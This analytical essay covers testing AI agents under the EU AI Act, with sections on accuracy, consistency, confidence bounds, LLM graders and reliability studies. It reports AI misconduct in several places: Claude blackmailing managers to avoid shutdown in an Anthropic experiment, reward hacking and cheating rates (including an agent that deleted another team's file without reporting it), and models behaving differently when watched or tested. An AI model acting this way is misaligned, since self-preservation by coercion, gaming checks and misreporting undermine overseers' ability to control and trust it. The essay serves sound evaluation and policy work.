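The two-tool example assumes that everyone knows which applicants are qualified. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many tasks for AI agents have no such right answer, which makes accuracy and consistency poor measures of the agents' performance. They consider robustness more suitable but think the Act treats it too narrowly.

Accuracy is a good measure for an image recognition system, because testers can compare its answers with the images' labels. The paper contrasts this system with an agent that allocates limited housing assistance. The agent must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so people may reasonably disagree about which family should come first. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate the percentage of correct decisions.

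An average score can mislead even where correct answers exist. Agents often do very well at some tasks and fail badly at others that seem no harder, a pattern researchers call "jaggedness". An agent could score 95% across a set of office tasks and still fail nearly every time at the one task a customer needs. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect to be monitored but behave differently otherwise. A test of such an agent would not show how it performs in use, however many tasks the test covered.

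Their criticism of consistency follows from their criticism of accuracy. Consistency in the sense of stable average accuracy is useless when nobody can measure accuracy, but this criticism does not apply to consistency between repeated runs. Suppose the housing agent receives the same files on Monday and Tuesday and chooses a different family each day. The housing office can see that the choice depended on chance without deciding which family deserved the home. Comparing repeated runs can therefore be most useful where accuracy is hardest to define. The office might accept chance as a fair way to choose between equally urgent cases, but it should decide that openly instead of leaving it to variation in the software.

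Robustness also does not require a single right answer, because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change. This matters for agents, since their failures often develop over time and through contact with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research that found adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. Testing each algorithm alone could easily have missed the collusion. Article 15(4) mentions interaction with other systems, so it might require providers to prepare for such cases.

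One criticism is that the Act treats robustness too narrowly, mainly as resistance to technical faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. For systems that change after release, it focuses almost entirely on biased feedback loops, which leaves out agents whose objectives change or that pursue the right goal by unacceptable means.

In an experiment the paper uses as an example, Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad business goal and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A backup system would not have prevented this, because no component had failed.

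The criticism persuasively describes the Act's emphasis, but the Act's wording is more flexible than the criticism suggests. Under Article 15(4), robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, so other measures are possible and may be necessary. Recital 75 refers to harmful or undesirable behaviour, which would naturally include blackmail, and an authority could rely on it to interpret robustness broadly. The provider would still have to work out for itself which kinds of undesirable behaviour to test for.

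The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and expressly allows probabilistic thresholds, which is a good argument against the claim that it demands determinism and that a variable system can never comply. It does not resolve the objection from Gardhouse and colleagues, which is about what to measure. A provider cannot show that the housing agent is wrong in fewer than 2% of cases if nobody can say which cases are wrong.

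Defining hazards by outcome solves part of the problem, because the provider can still count clear failures, such as giving a home to someone who is not eligible. But the Act offers no obvious way to measure how well the agent chooses among eligible families.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This fits the stable-average reading, because a provider that cannot detect such changes cannot show that performance has remained stable. Their conclusion does not cover an agent whose runs vary within limits that the provider has measured and continues to monitor.

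### The standard on accuracy and robustness

A harmonised standard could settle many of these questions, but the one on accuracy and robustness is among the least advanced. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover both in prEN 18229-2, the second part of their AI trustworthiness framework. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the working group had finished its draft and was about to send it to the Commission, the last step before public enquiry.

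The plan then changed, and by July Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. On 4 August, CEN-CENELEC began new projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. The old title still causes confusion. The German catalogue lists CEN-CENELEC's draft of Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that describes transparency.

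The split matches the European Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness separately. It also leaves both subjects behind the rest of the series. CEN-CENELEC's draft on human oversight, for example, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026. A 28 October notice on the CEN-CENELEC website described the committee's work as in the "final stretch" before publication, but neither Part 4 nor Part 5 appears to have reached public enquiry by early December.

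Nothing published so far shows whether either part will deal with repeated runs. CEN-CENELEC says Part 4 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on the accuracy of AI systems in any sector, but its summary doesn't explain how to measure accuracy. For Part 5, CEN-CENELEC seems to have released little more than the title and the starting date. Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 version of the earlier combined draft but described only its general scope, because the drafts were confidential.

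Existing work on robustness does not necessarily fill the gap. ISO/IEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* sets out statistical methods that explore a wide range of possible inputs. These methods are a good way to find out whether a semicolon in a CV changes the applicant's score. But testing 10,000 different CVs once each doesn't show whether the tool would give the same CV the same score twice.

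The Commission's request calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. A standard could meet this request and still define accuracy as the share of correct answers in a single run of a test set. The fixed tool and the random tool would then both score about 90%. To distinguish them, the standard would have to require several runs on the same applications and a separate figure for how often the answers differ.

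## Testing against thresholds set in advance

Under Article 9(8), providers must test a high-risk AI system whenever appropriate during development, and in any case before it goes on the market or into service. Under Article 9(6), they test to find the most suitable measures against risks and to make sure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. They must decide beforehand what result counts as a pass, because the European Commission's current text requires them to test "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

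A metric is whatever the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the recruitment tool scores too low. A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may happen, for example to 0.2% of cases. The provider has to set the limit in advance because it could otherwise find a failure rate of 0.4% and then decide that 0.5% is acceptable.

Article 9(8) doesn't specify how many runs a test needs or how certain the provider must be of the result. The observed failure rate in a small test depends heavily on luck, so a provider should compare the threshold with the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. For example, if the limit is 0.2% and the tool fails once in 500 runs, the observed rate equals the limit, but the upper bound is about 0.9% at 95% confidence, so the test doesn't establish that the tool meets the limit.

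### A test plan in six steps

For the recruitment tool, the plan could look like this:

1. Define failure: a qualified applicant gets a score below the employer's cut-off.
2. Choose the population of cases: applications from qualified people, in the languages and for the kinds of jobs that the tool is meant to handle.
3. Fix the threshold and the confidence level, here 0.2% and 95%.
4. Choose how many applications to test and how many times to run each one.
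5. Run the test, count the failures and compute the upper confidence bound.
6. Release the tool only if the bound is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise, improve the tool and test it again on new applications.

Defining failure already involves choosing whom to protect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies, uses hiring as an example in its guidance on automated tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out unqualified ones. The definition above protects qualified applicants. An employer worried about hiring an unlicensed electrician would need a second metric with its own threshold.

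The result depends on the population as well as the definition. If one applicant in five is qualified, a tool that wrongly rejects 0.2% of qualified applicants will wrongly reject only 0.04% of all applicants. A provider could make its tool look five times better by switching from the first figure to the second after the test, so the plan should also specify the denominator in advance. To establish who is qualified, two experienced recruiters could judge each application without seeing the tool's score, with a third deciding when they disagree.

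The test should use the same settings as the product. The International Network warns that different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Server load can also affect the output, so a provider shouldn't do all its runs when load is low. A cache that stores earlier answers would return the first answer on every repeat run, so the provider should switch it off unless customers will use it too.

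Developers must not adjust the tool on the applications they will use for the final test. The International Network calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. These shares don't suit a test for rare failures. With 2,000 applications, the final test would get 400 to 600, too few to show that the failure rate is below 0.5%. The provider should first set aside as many applications as the final test needs, then tune the tool on the rest.

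The guidance also recommends preregistration, a practice from scientific research in which testers document and approve their plan before collecting data. This is a sensible way to meet the "prior defined" requirement. A dated plan in the risk management file would let an authority check whether the provider changed the threshold after seeing the results.

The EU, the UK and the US all belong to the network, but its guidance does not bind providers under the AI Act. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so a provider that followed every recommendation would still have to decide whether its evidence was strong enough.

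### How many runs a test needs

If a tool fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a failure rate of 0.2% or more at 95% confidence, the provider needs enough runs that a tool with a rate of 0.2% would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

$$0.998^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998} \approx 1496.4$$

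The provider therefore needs 1,497 runs without a failure.

If a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. It follows from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%.

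Some common statistical methods give absurd answers when a test finds no failures. The textbook formula for a confidence interval adds and subtracts a margin based on the observed failure rate. If that rate is zero, the margin is also zero, which would mean that the tool never fails. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results, has the same weakness, because results with no failures can only produce samples with no failures. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for small AI evaluations more generally, after simulating tests with fewer than 100 cases.

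The 95% confidence level means that a tool with a failure rate of 0.2% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular tool is good enough. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the failure rate is below 0.2%, but it needs a starting assumption about that rate. If the provider starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, it needs 1,496 clean runs to be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.2%, so the choice of method hardly affects the number of runs here.

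A test can also allow for some failures, but it then needs more runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 |
| 1 | 2,371 |
| 2 | 3,146 |
| 5 | 5,254 |

The provider has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 1,497 runs, sees one failure and decides to continue to 2,371. This gives a tool with a failure rate of exactly 0.2% a second chance to pass, and raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Retesting raises the probability further. If a provider tests ten versions of its tool, each with a failure rate of 0.2%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The test plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence from later ones.

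The smallest test often fails tools that meet the limit. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,497 runs without a failure. To raise its chance of passing to about 80%, the provider would need roughly 9,720 runs and could allow 12 failures. A provider can save money with the short test if its tool is very reliable, but has to pay for a long one if the tool only just meets the limit.

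### Repeated runs are not new cases

All these figures assume independent runs on separately chosen applications. A provider with only 300 suitable applications might run each five times and report 1,500 runs without a failure. This is much weaker evidence than 1,500 runs without a failure on different applications, because a tool that reads a CV correctly once will probably read it correctly again.

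Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-case correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if the result of one run gives no clue to the next run on the same application, and 1 if all runs on an application always have the same result. With *m* runs per application, the design effect shows how much the overlap inflates the variance of the average:

$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 1,500 runs then contain about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% instead of 0.2%.

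This is an approximation, because the formula describes the variance of an average and was not designed for tests with no failures. The provider also cannot estimate the correlation from such a test, since every run had the same result. The provider could estimate it from a more common error, such as misread employment dates, although the two kinds of error may behave differently. The cautious solution is to assume a correlation of 1 and count only the 300 applications, which gives a bound of 1%.

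In practice, the correlation can be high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 16 models, each run five times on each of 99 programming problems with two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs. In the 14 models that could be properly compared, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At the median, the design effect for five runs is almost 4, and 1,500 clean runs would give a bound of about 0.8%. These figures come from coding tasks at a temperature of 0.3. More random settings would probably lower the correlation, so the maker of a recruitment tool has to measure the correlation in its own system.

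The right calculation also depends on what the provider wants to know. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, summarises a February 2026 publication and distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The maker of the recruitment tool needs to know its generalised accuracy, because next year's applicants are not in the test set.

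Confusing the two can make a result look too certain or too uncertain. Zhou and colleagues calculated confidence intervals as if all runs were independent. These intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for performance on new problems. They were about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the 99 problems tested, because the calculation treated lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random noise. With correct intervals for new problems, the test could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacently ranked models.

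Reworded copies of a case are also not independent of the original. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of illegal behaviour by AI agents under EU law, expanded 60 original requests into 600 and ran each one ten times. It groups the 600 requests by original when calculating uncertainty. A provider that makes ten versions of each of 300 applicants' CVs by changing the spacing and wording should do the same. The versions are useful for measuring input sensitivity, but the sample is still 300 applicants.

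### Dividing the budget between cases and runs

If applications were free, the provider would get the most information per run by running each application once. But suitable applications are expensive, because recruiters have to judge who is qualified. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per case that makes an average result as precise as possible for a given budget:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

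Here *c<sub>p</sub>* is the cost of preparing a case and *c<sub>g</sub>* the cost of a run. The original version uses two variances in place of *ρ* but is equivalent. If an application costs €20 to prepare, a run costs €0.20 and the correlation is 0.5, ten runs per application is best. Five runs would be almost as good, with a variance only about 4% higher for the same money.

Repeating the same cases soon adds little precision. In the programming test, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, because the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of problems. The main reason to repeat runs is to find out how much of the failure rate comes from chance and how much from applications that the tool always gets wrong. A single run per application can't separate the two, but according to the same study, two or three runs per case are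 enough to estimate both.

In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently from run to run than logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. A provider would respond differently to these two patterns, because running the system several times reduces only the random errors.

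The provider of the recruitment tool could run 1,497 different applications once each to test the threshold, and then run 100 of them several more times to measure the variation between runs.

### Success on average and success every time

An average success rate can obscure how often a system fails over repeated use. Suppose an AI agent schedules an employer's interviews every Monday and succeeds 90% of the time. If the runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight weeks in a row is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. An employer who knew only the 90% figure might not expect at least one failure in most eight-week periods.

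This figure depends on how the failures are spread, as well as on the average. The following table compares what happens if three agents, which each succeed in 90% of runs, each do a randomly chosen task eight times.

| How the agent fails | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| It fails 10% of the time on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| It never fails on half the tasks and fails 20% of the time on the others | almost 100% | 58% |
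| It always fails on 10% of the tasks and never on the others | 90% | 90% |

The middle column shows pass@k, a popular measure in which *k* is the number of attempts. It is reasonable for a programmer who can have a model write eight versions of a function and keep the one that works. It is usually wrong for a high-risk system, because a rejected applicant is not assessed another seven times. The last column fits tasks in which every attempt must succeed. To calculate it, the provider should find the probability of eight successes for each task and average the results. Raising the overall average to the eighth power instead would give 43% for all three agents.

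The International Network notes that such choices change what a test measures, and mentions worst-case statistics as an option for risk assessment. For comparing models, *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends replacing pass@k with an estimate of the probability of success and a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The paper found that this gives stable rankings with far fewer runs.

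Official guidance has so far dealt mainly with single answers. The network's document excludes tests of agents because they raise further issues, such as reliability and the setup of the software around the model. In early 2026 NIST consulted on a draft guide to automated tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded by pointing NIST to the researchers' own work on the reliability of agents.

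### When one model grades another

Ordinary software can easily check 1,497 scores against a cut-off. But the recruitment tool also writes comments on applicants, and someone has to read each comment to see whether it misrepresents the CV. To save time, many developers have a second language model grade the comments, so the measured failure rate includes that model's mistakes.

These mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the tool writes 10,000 comments, 20 of which are seriously wrong. The grader catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the correct comments, which is about 100. It therefore reports 118 failures, nearly six times the true number. The provider can correct most of this error with little effort by having people read the 118 flagged comments. The two missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 9,882 comments that nobody has read.

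A provider can measure how many failures the grader misses by giving it comments with known errors. If the grader catches only half of them, the provider would need 2,995 runs without a detected failure, instead of 1,497, to show that the true failure rate is below 0.2%. The known errors should resemble the tool's real ones, since a grader may spot an invented university but overlook a subtle exaggeration.

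Graders also have systematic biases, which more runs can't average out. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* cites studies suggesting that LLM graders give higher marks to longer answers and to those from models in their own family. The institute proposes a statistical model that estimates these biases together with the performance of the system under test, and that can include separate terms for the type of grader and the length of the answer. This method requires some outputs that both people and LLMs have graded.

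For more common failures, a provider can use prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine grades with a small number of human ones. The basic version works like this:

1. The grader marks a large number of outputs.
2. People mark a smaller, randomly chosen set, and the grader marks that set too.
3. The provider calculates the average difference between the human and machine grades in the smaller set.
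4. It adds this difference to the grader's result for the large set.

Suppose the grader finds misleading statements in 11% of 5,000 comments. In another 400 comments, it finds them in 10% and people find them in 8%. The grader is therefore about 2 percentage points too strict, and the corrected estimate is 11% − 2%, or 9%. If the grader and the people disagreed on 16 of the 400 comments, the results compare as follows:

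| Method | Estimated failure rate | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 11% | ±0.9 points |
| People alone | 8% | ±2.7 points |
| Combined | 9% | ±2.1 points |

The grader's result has the narrowest margin of error, but that margin does not account for the grader's bias. The combined estimate has a wider margin that accounts for this bias, and it is still more precise than the estimate from the 400 human grades alone.

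The correction still matters when a machine grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies that ran statistical tests directly on machine grades, and found that they too often reported differences that did not exist. For many measures of agreement, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Large numbers of machine grades make even a small bias look statistically significant. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers the correction worthwhile if the squared correlation between human and machine grades is at least 0.4, and the grader too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

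The paper's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human grades, but 15 is too few to reliably show how the grader handles rare failures. If the tool fails in 0.2% of cases, 15 randomly chosen outputs have only a 3% chance of including even one failure.

### Testing on real applicants

Article 9(7) allows providers to test a system in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. These tests can show things that a laboratory test can't, such as how often recruiters notice a wrong score in their daily work. Testing in this way does not count as placing the system on the market if it meets the Act's conditions.

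The option of real-world testing already exists, although most of the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* records that the rules on such testing became applicable on 2 August 2026. They originally covered only Annex III systems, but the European Union's 2026 amendments extended them to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world testing and set up its own framework.

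The conditions in *Article 60* resemble those for a clinical trial. The main ones for the maker of the recruitment tool are:

- It must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the approval is automatic, unless national law rules this out.
- It must register the trial in the EU database.
- The trial may last no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
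- Applicants must give informed consent. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and may ask the provider to delete their data.
- Qualified people must oversee the trial.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the tool's output.

The last condition affects the design of the trial. If the employer fills the job before anyone notices that the tool wrongly rejected an applicant, nobody can fully reverse the rejection. In a safer design, recruiters would decide without the tool while it scores the same applications in the background. This would measure the tool's errors but not how recruiters react to its scores. To study their reactions, the provider could let recruiters use the scores, with a colleague reviewing every rejection before the employer sends it.

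The time limit and the need for consent also keep these trials small. An employer that receives 3,000 applications a year gets 1,500 in six months. If half of the applicants consent and one in five is qualified, the trial covers 150 qualified applicants. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2%, ten times the threshold. Applicants who consent may also differ from those who refuse. For example, people who have experienced discrimination may be less willing to take part. A real-world trial is therefore better for finding unexpected problems and studying recruiters than for demonstrating a low failure rate.

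The provider is liable under applicable national and EU law for any damage the trial causes. It must report any serious incident, and suspend or end the trial unless it can reduce the risk immediately.

### Failures too rare to test for

A lower threshold requires more test runs. In the earlier example, one hazard was that the tool would reveal confidential details, such as a secret address, and the assumed probability was one in 100,000 applications. Showing by direct testing that the rate is no higher would require about 300,000 different applications without a failure, equal to the tool's entire workload for three years.

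In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that safety-critical software needs. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion hours (some 340,000 years) without a failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than 300 years. Using several different versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because testing can't establish that they fail independently either.

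Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. They pointed out that a record without failures proves little by itself. If observers initially know nothing about the failure rate and a system runs for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. By this reasoning, if the recruitment tool handled 100,000 applications in a year without revealing an address, there would still be about a 50% chance that it would reveal at least one in the following year.

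Unlike tests of flight software, language model runs can cost less than a cent each, and thousands can take place at the same time. Three million runs may therefore be affordable, but three million different, realistic applications with reliable answers are not. Repeating a few hundred applications ten thousand times each would not replace that many different ones.

A better approach is to test the dangerous situation directly. Suppose one CV in 1,000 contains confidential details of this kind. The overall rate stays within one in 100,000 if the tool copies the details from no more than 1% of these CVs. To show this at 95% confidence, the provider needs to test 299 different prepared CVs with confidential details and see no failures, instead of testing 300,000 ordinary applications. The result depends on the estimate of one in 1,000, which needs its own evidence, and on whether the prepared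 CVs resemble real ones. The provider can test a filter for addresses in the same way, but it can't assume that the filter's errors are independent of the model's.

For catastrophic failures, even this may not be enough, and the provider then has to limit what the system can do. For example, if software removes addresses from a CV before the model receives it, the model can't copy the removed addresses. The provider still has to test how often the removal fails, but that is easier to test.

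### Cases unlike those in the test

A bound applies only to the population the test cases came from. If 1% of applicants have two surnames, a random sample of 1,497 applications will contain about 15 of them. If there are no failures in the whole sample, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.2% for all applicants but 18% for those with two surnames. To show that the rate is below 0.2% for people with two surnames as well, the provider needs 1,497 applications from them alone. It can include extra applications from small groups and give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

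Providers can't do this for every conceivable group, so the plan has to set priorities. The strongest candidates are groups that discrimination law protects and people with unusual CVs, such as those returning to work after a long illness. For other groups, a looser threshold that the provider can actually test is more informative than a strict one tested on only a handful of people.

The applicant population also changes. A test on applications from 2026 is a poor guide to the tool's performance in 2028 if by then most applicants use AI to write their CVs. The same problem arises immediately if the provider tests the tool on applications for office jobs and then sells it to hospitals.

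Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Some mention the test in their written reasoning, and the International Network asks evaluators to report this. But a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them, and measuring that is an open research problem. The provider can at least avoid obvious signs, such as giving 300 test applicants the same address, 1 Example Street.

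## How consistently current systems perform

Most published benchmarks report a single accuracy figure, often from one run of each task, which gives little information about how much a system's behaviour varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, measured this variation directly in AI agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

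### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The study divides reliability into four dimensions, which the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with rewording, faulty tools and new data formats? | Five rewordings of each task, simulated faults and changed formats |
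| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success rate? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model reviews the record of each run |

The researchers tested the agents on GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks such as web research, and on τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service and requires the agent to change bookings and issue refunds. They set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported this setting, so most of the variation they measured came from sources other than sampling, such as server load.

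For each task, they calculated the consistency of the outcome from the share of successful runs, *p*:

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because its result never changes. In the earlier example of two tools with 90% accuracy, the tool that always rejects the same people would therefore score 1, while the tool that rejects people at random would score about 0.64. A provider should read this measure together with accuracy and the errors in each group.

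Accuracy rose steadily over the two years on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but serious failures. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, where incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

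Consistency improved little. Every model often failed tasks it had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. A provider can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make results vary less.

Simulated faults and changed data formats caused most models little trouble, but rewording affected some of them much more than others. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on the airline tasks, but several did markedly worse on the general tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a booking system allows only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can start a different search. This difference supports giving a high-risk system a narrow task.

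A model's stated confidence may be a poor basis for deciding which cases a person should check. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but on the airline tasks all the agents were overconfident, and for most of them stated confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. If the recruitment tool passed only its "uncertain" applications to a recruiter, the recruiter might not see the ones the tool had misjudged.

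Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so measuring their reliability separately from their accuracy is still useful. It would be unnecessary for a perfectly accurate model, which would also be perfectly consistent.

The study has more serious limits. It kept only 26 airline tasks after removing flawed ones, so each task counts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. It used only one software setup per benchmark. It also ran agents at a temperature of 0, which may make them look steadier than they are at settings that give better accuracy. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the results do not cover GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Neither benchmark includes a high-risk use.

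### Repeated and altered cases in law, medicine and hiring

The evidence from high-risk uses is thinner and comes mostly from older models. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions based on real court cases, asking which party should win. When given the identical question several times at temperature 0, all three models sometimes favoured different parties on different runs. The questions were hard, with arguments on both sides, so answers to straightforward ones would probably vary less.

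*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) tested how four models responded when patients' messages were altered without changing the clinical facts, for instance by adding typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic language. The altered messages led to 7% to 9% more recommendations that patients manage their condition themselves. This shift is more worrying than variation in both directions, because patients who write less carefully would systematically receive less care.

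*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested 22 models by having them choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Most models tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt. All of them favoured candidates with women's names, even though the experiment swapped the names between the CVs. When the models rated each CV separately, the ratings for men and women differed negligibly. The maker of the recruitment tool therefore has a good reason to score applications one at a time, although separate scores still vary between runs.

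Run-to-run variation can easily look like input sensitivity. Suppose the tool's decision changes in 10% of cases when the provider alters the spacing of a CV. If the decision also changes in 6% of cases when the provider submits the same CV twice, only about 4 percentage points are due to the spacing. A provider that compared one run of each version would attribute all 10 points to the spacing. The Princeton design avoids this mistake by repeating the original tasks as well as rewording them.

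### Cheating as a failure rate

Some companies and public bodies now report unwanted behaviour as a share of runs. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly, or crosses a boundary to reach its goal. The security company Gray Swan measures it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

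The results for some of the 20 models were:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. Each variant ran five times, giving about 125 runs for 25 scenarios, so a failure rate of 0.8% is one failed run. Even if all the runs were independent, one failure in 125 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% at 95% confidence. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

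The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A rate of 4% could mean that a model always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios or that it occasionally cheats in all of them. In the first case, the provider of a high-risk product could avoid the problem by not using the model for that kind of task, but in the second the provider would need a general safeguard.

These rates are useful for choosing a model and deciding what to test after an update. The three Google models in the table have rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so staying with the same supplier does not guarantee similar behaviour. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers training on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

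A provider cannot use these rates to predict how often its own product will cheat, because small changes in the setting can have large effects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the record of their teammates' work was visible but empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated. If several recruitment agents shared a record of past work, one agent's invented qualification could therefore encourage others to invent more.

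Instructions also affect behaviour. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more. The 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instructions, so an increase in a single model could partly be run-to-run variation and is much weaker evidence than the overall drop.

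The measured rate of cheating also depends on how thoroughly testers look for it. In the same study, models given the ordinary instructions passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs passed through cheating. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Different models, tools and definitions may explain much of the gap. NIST warns that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model.

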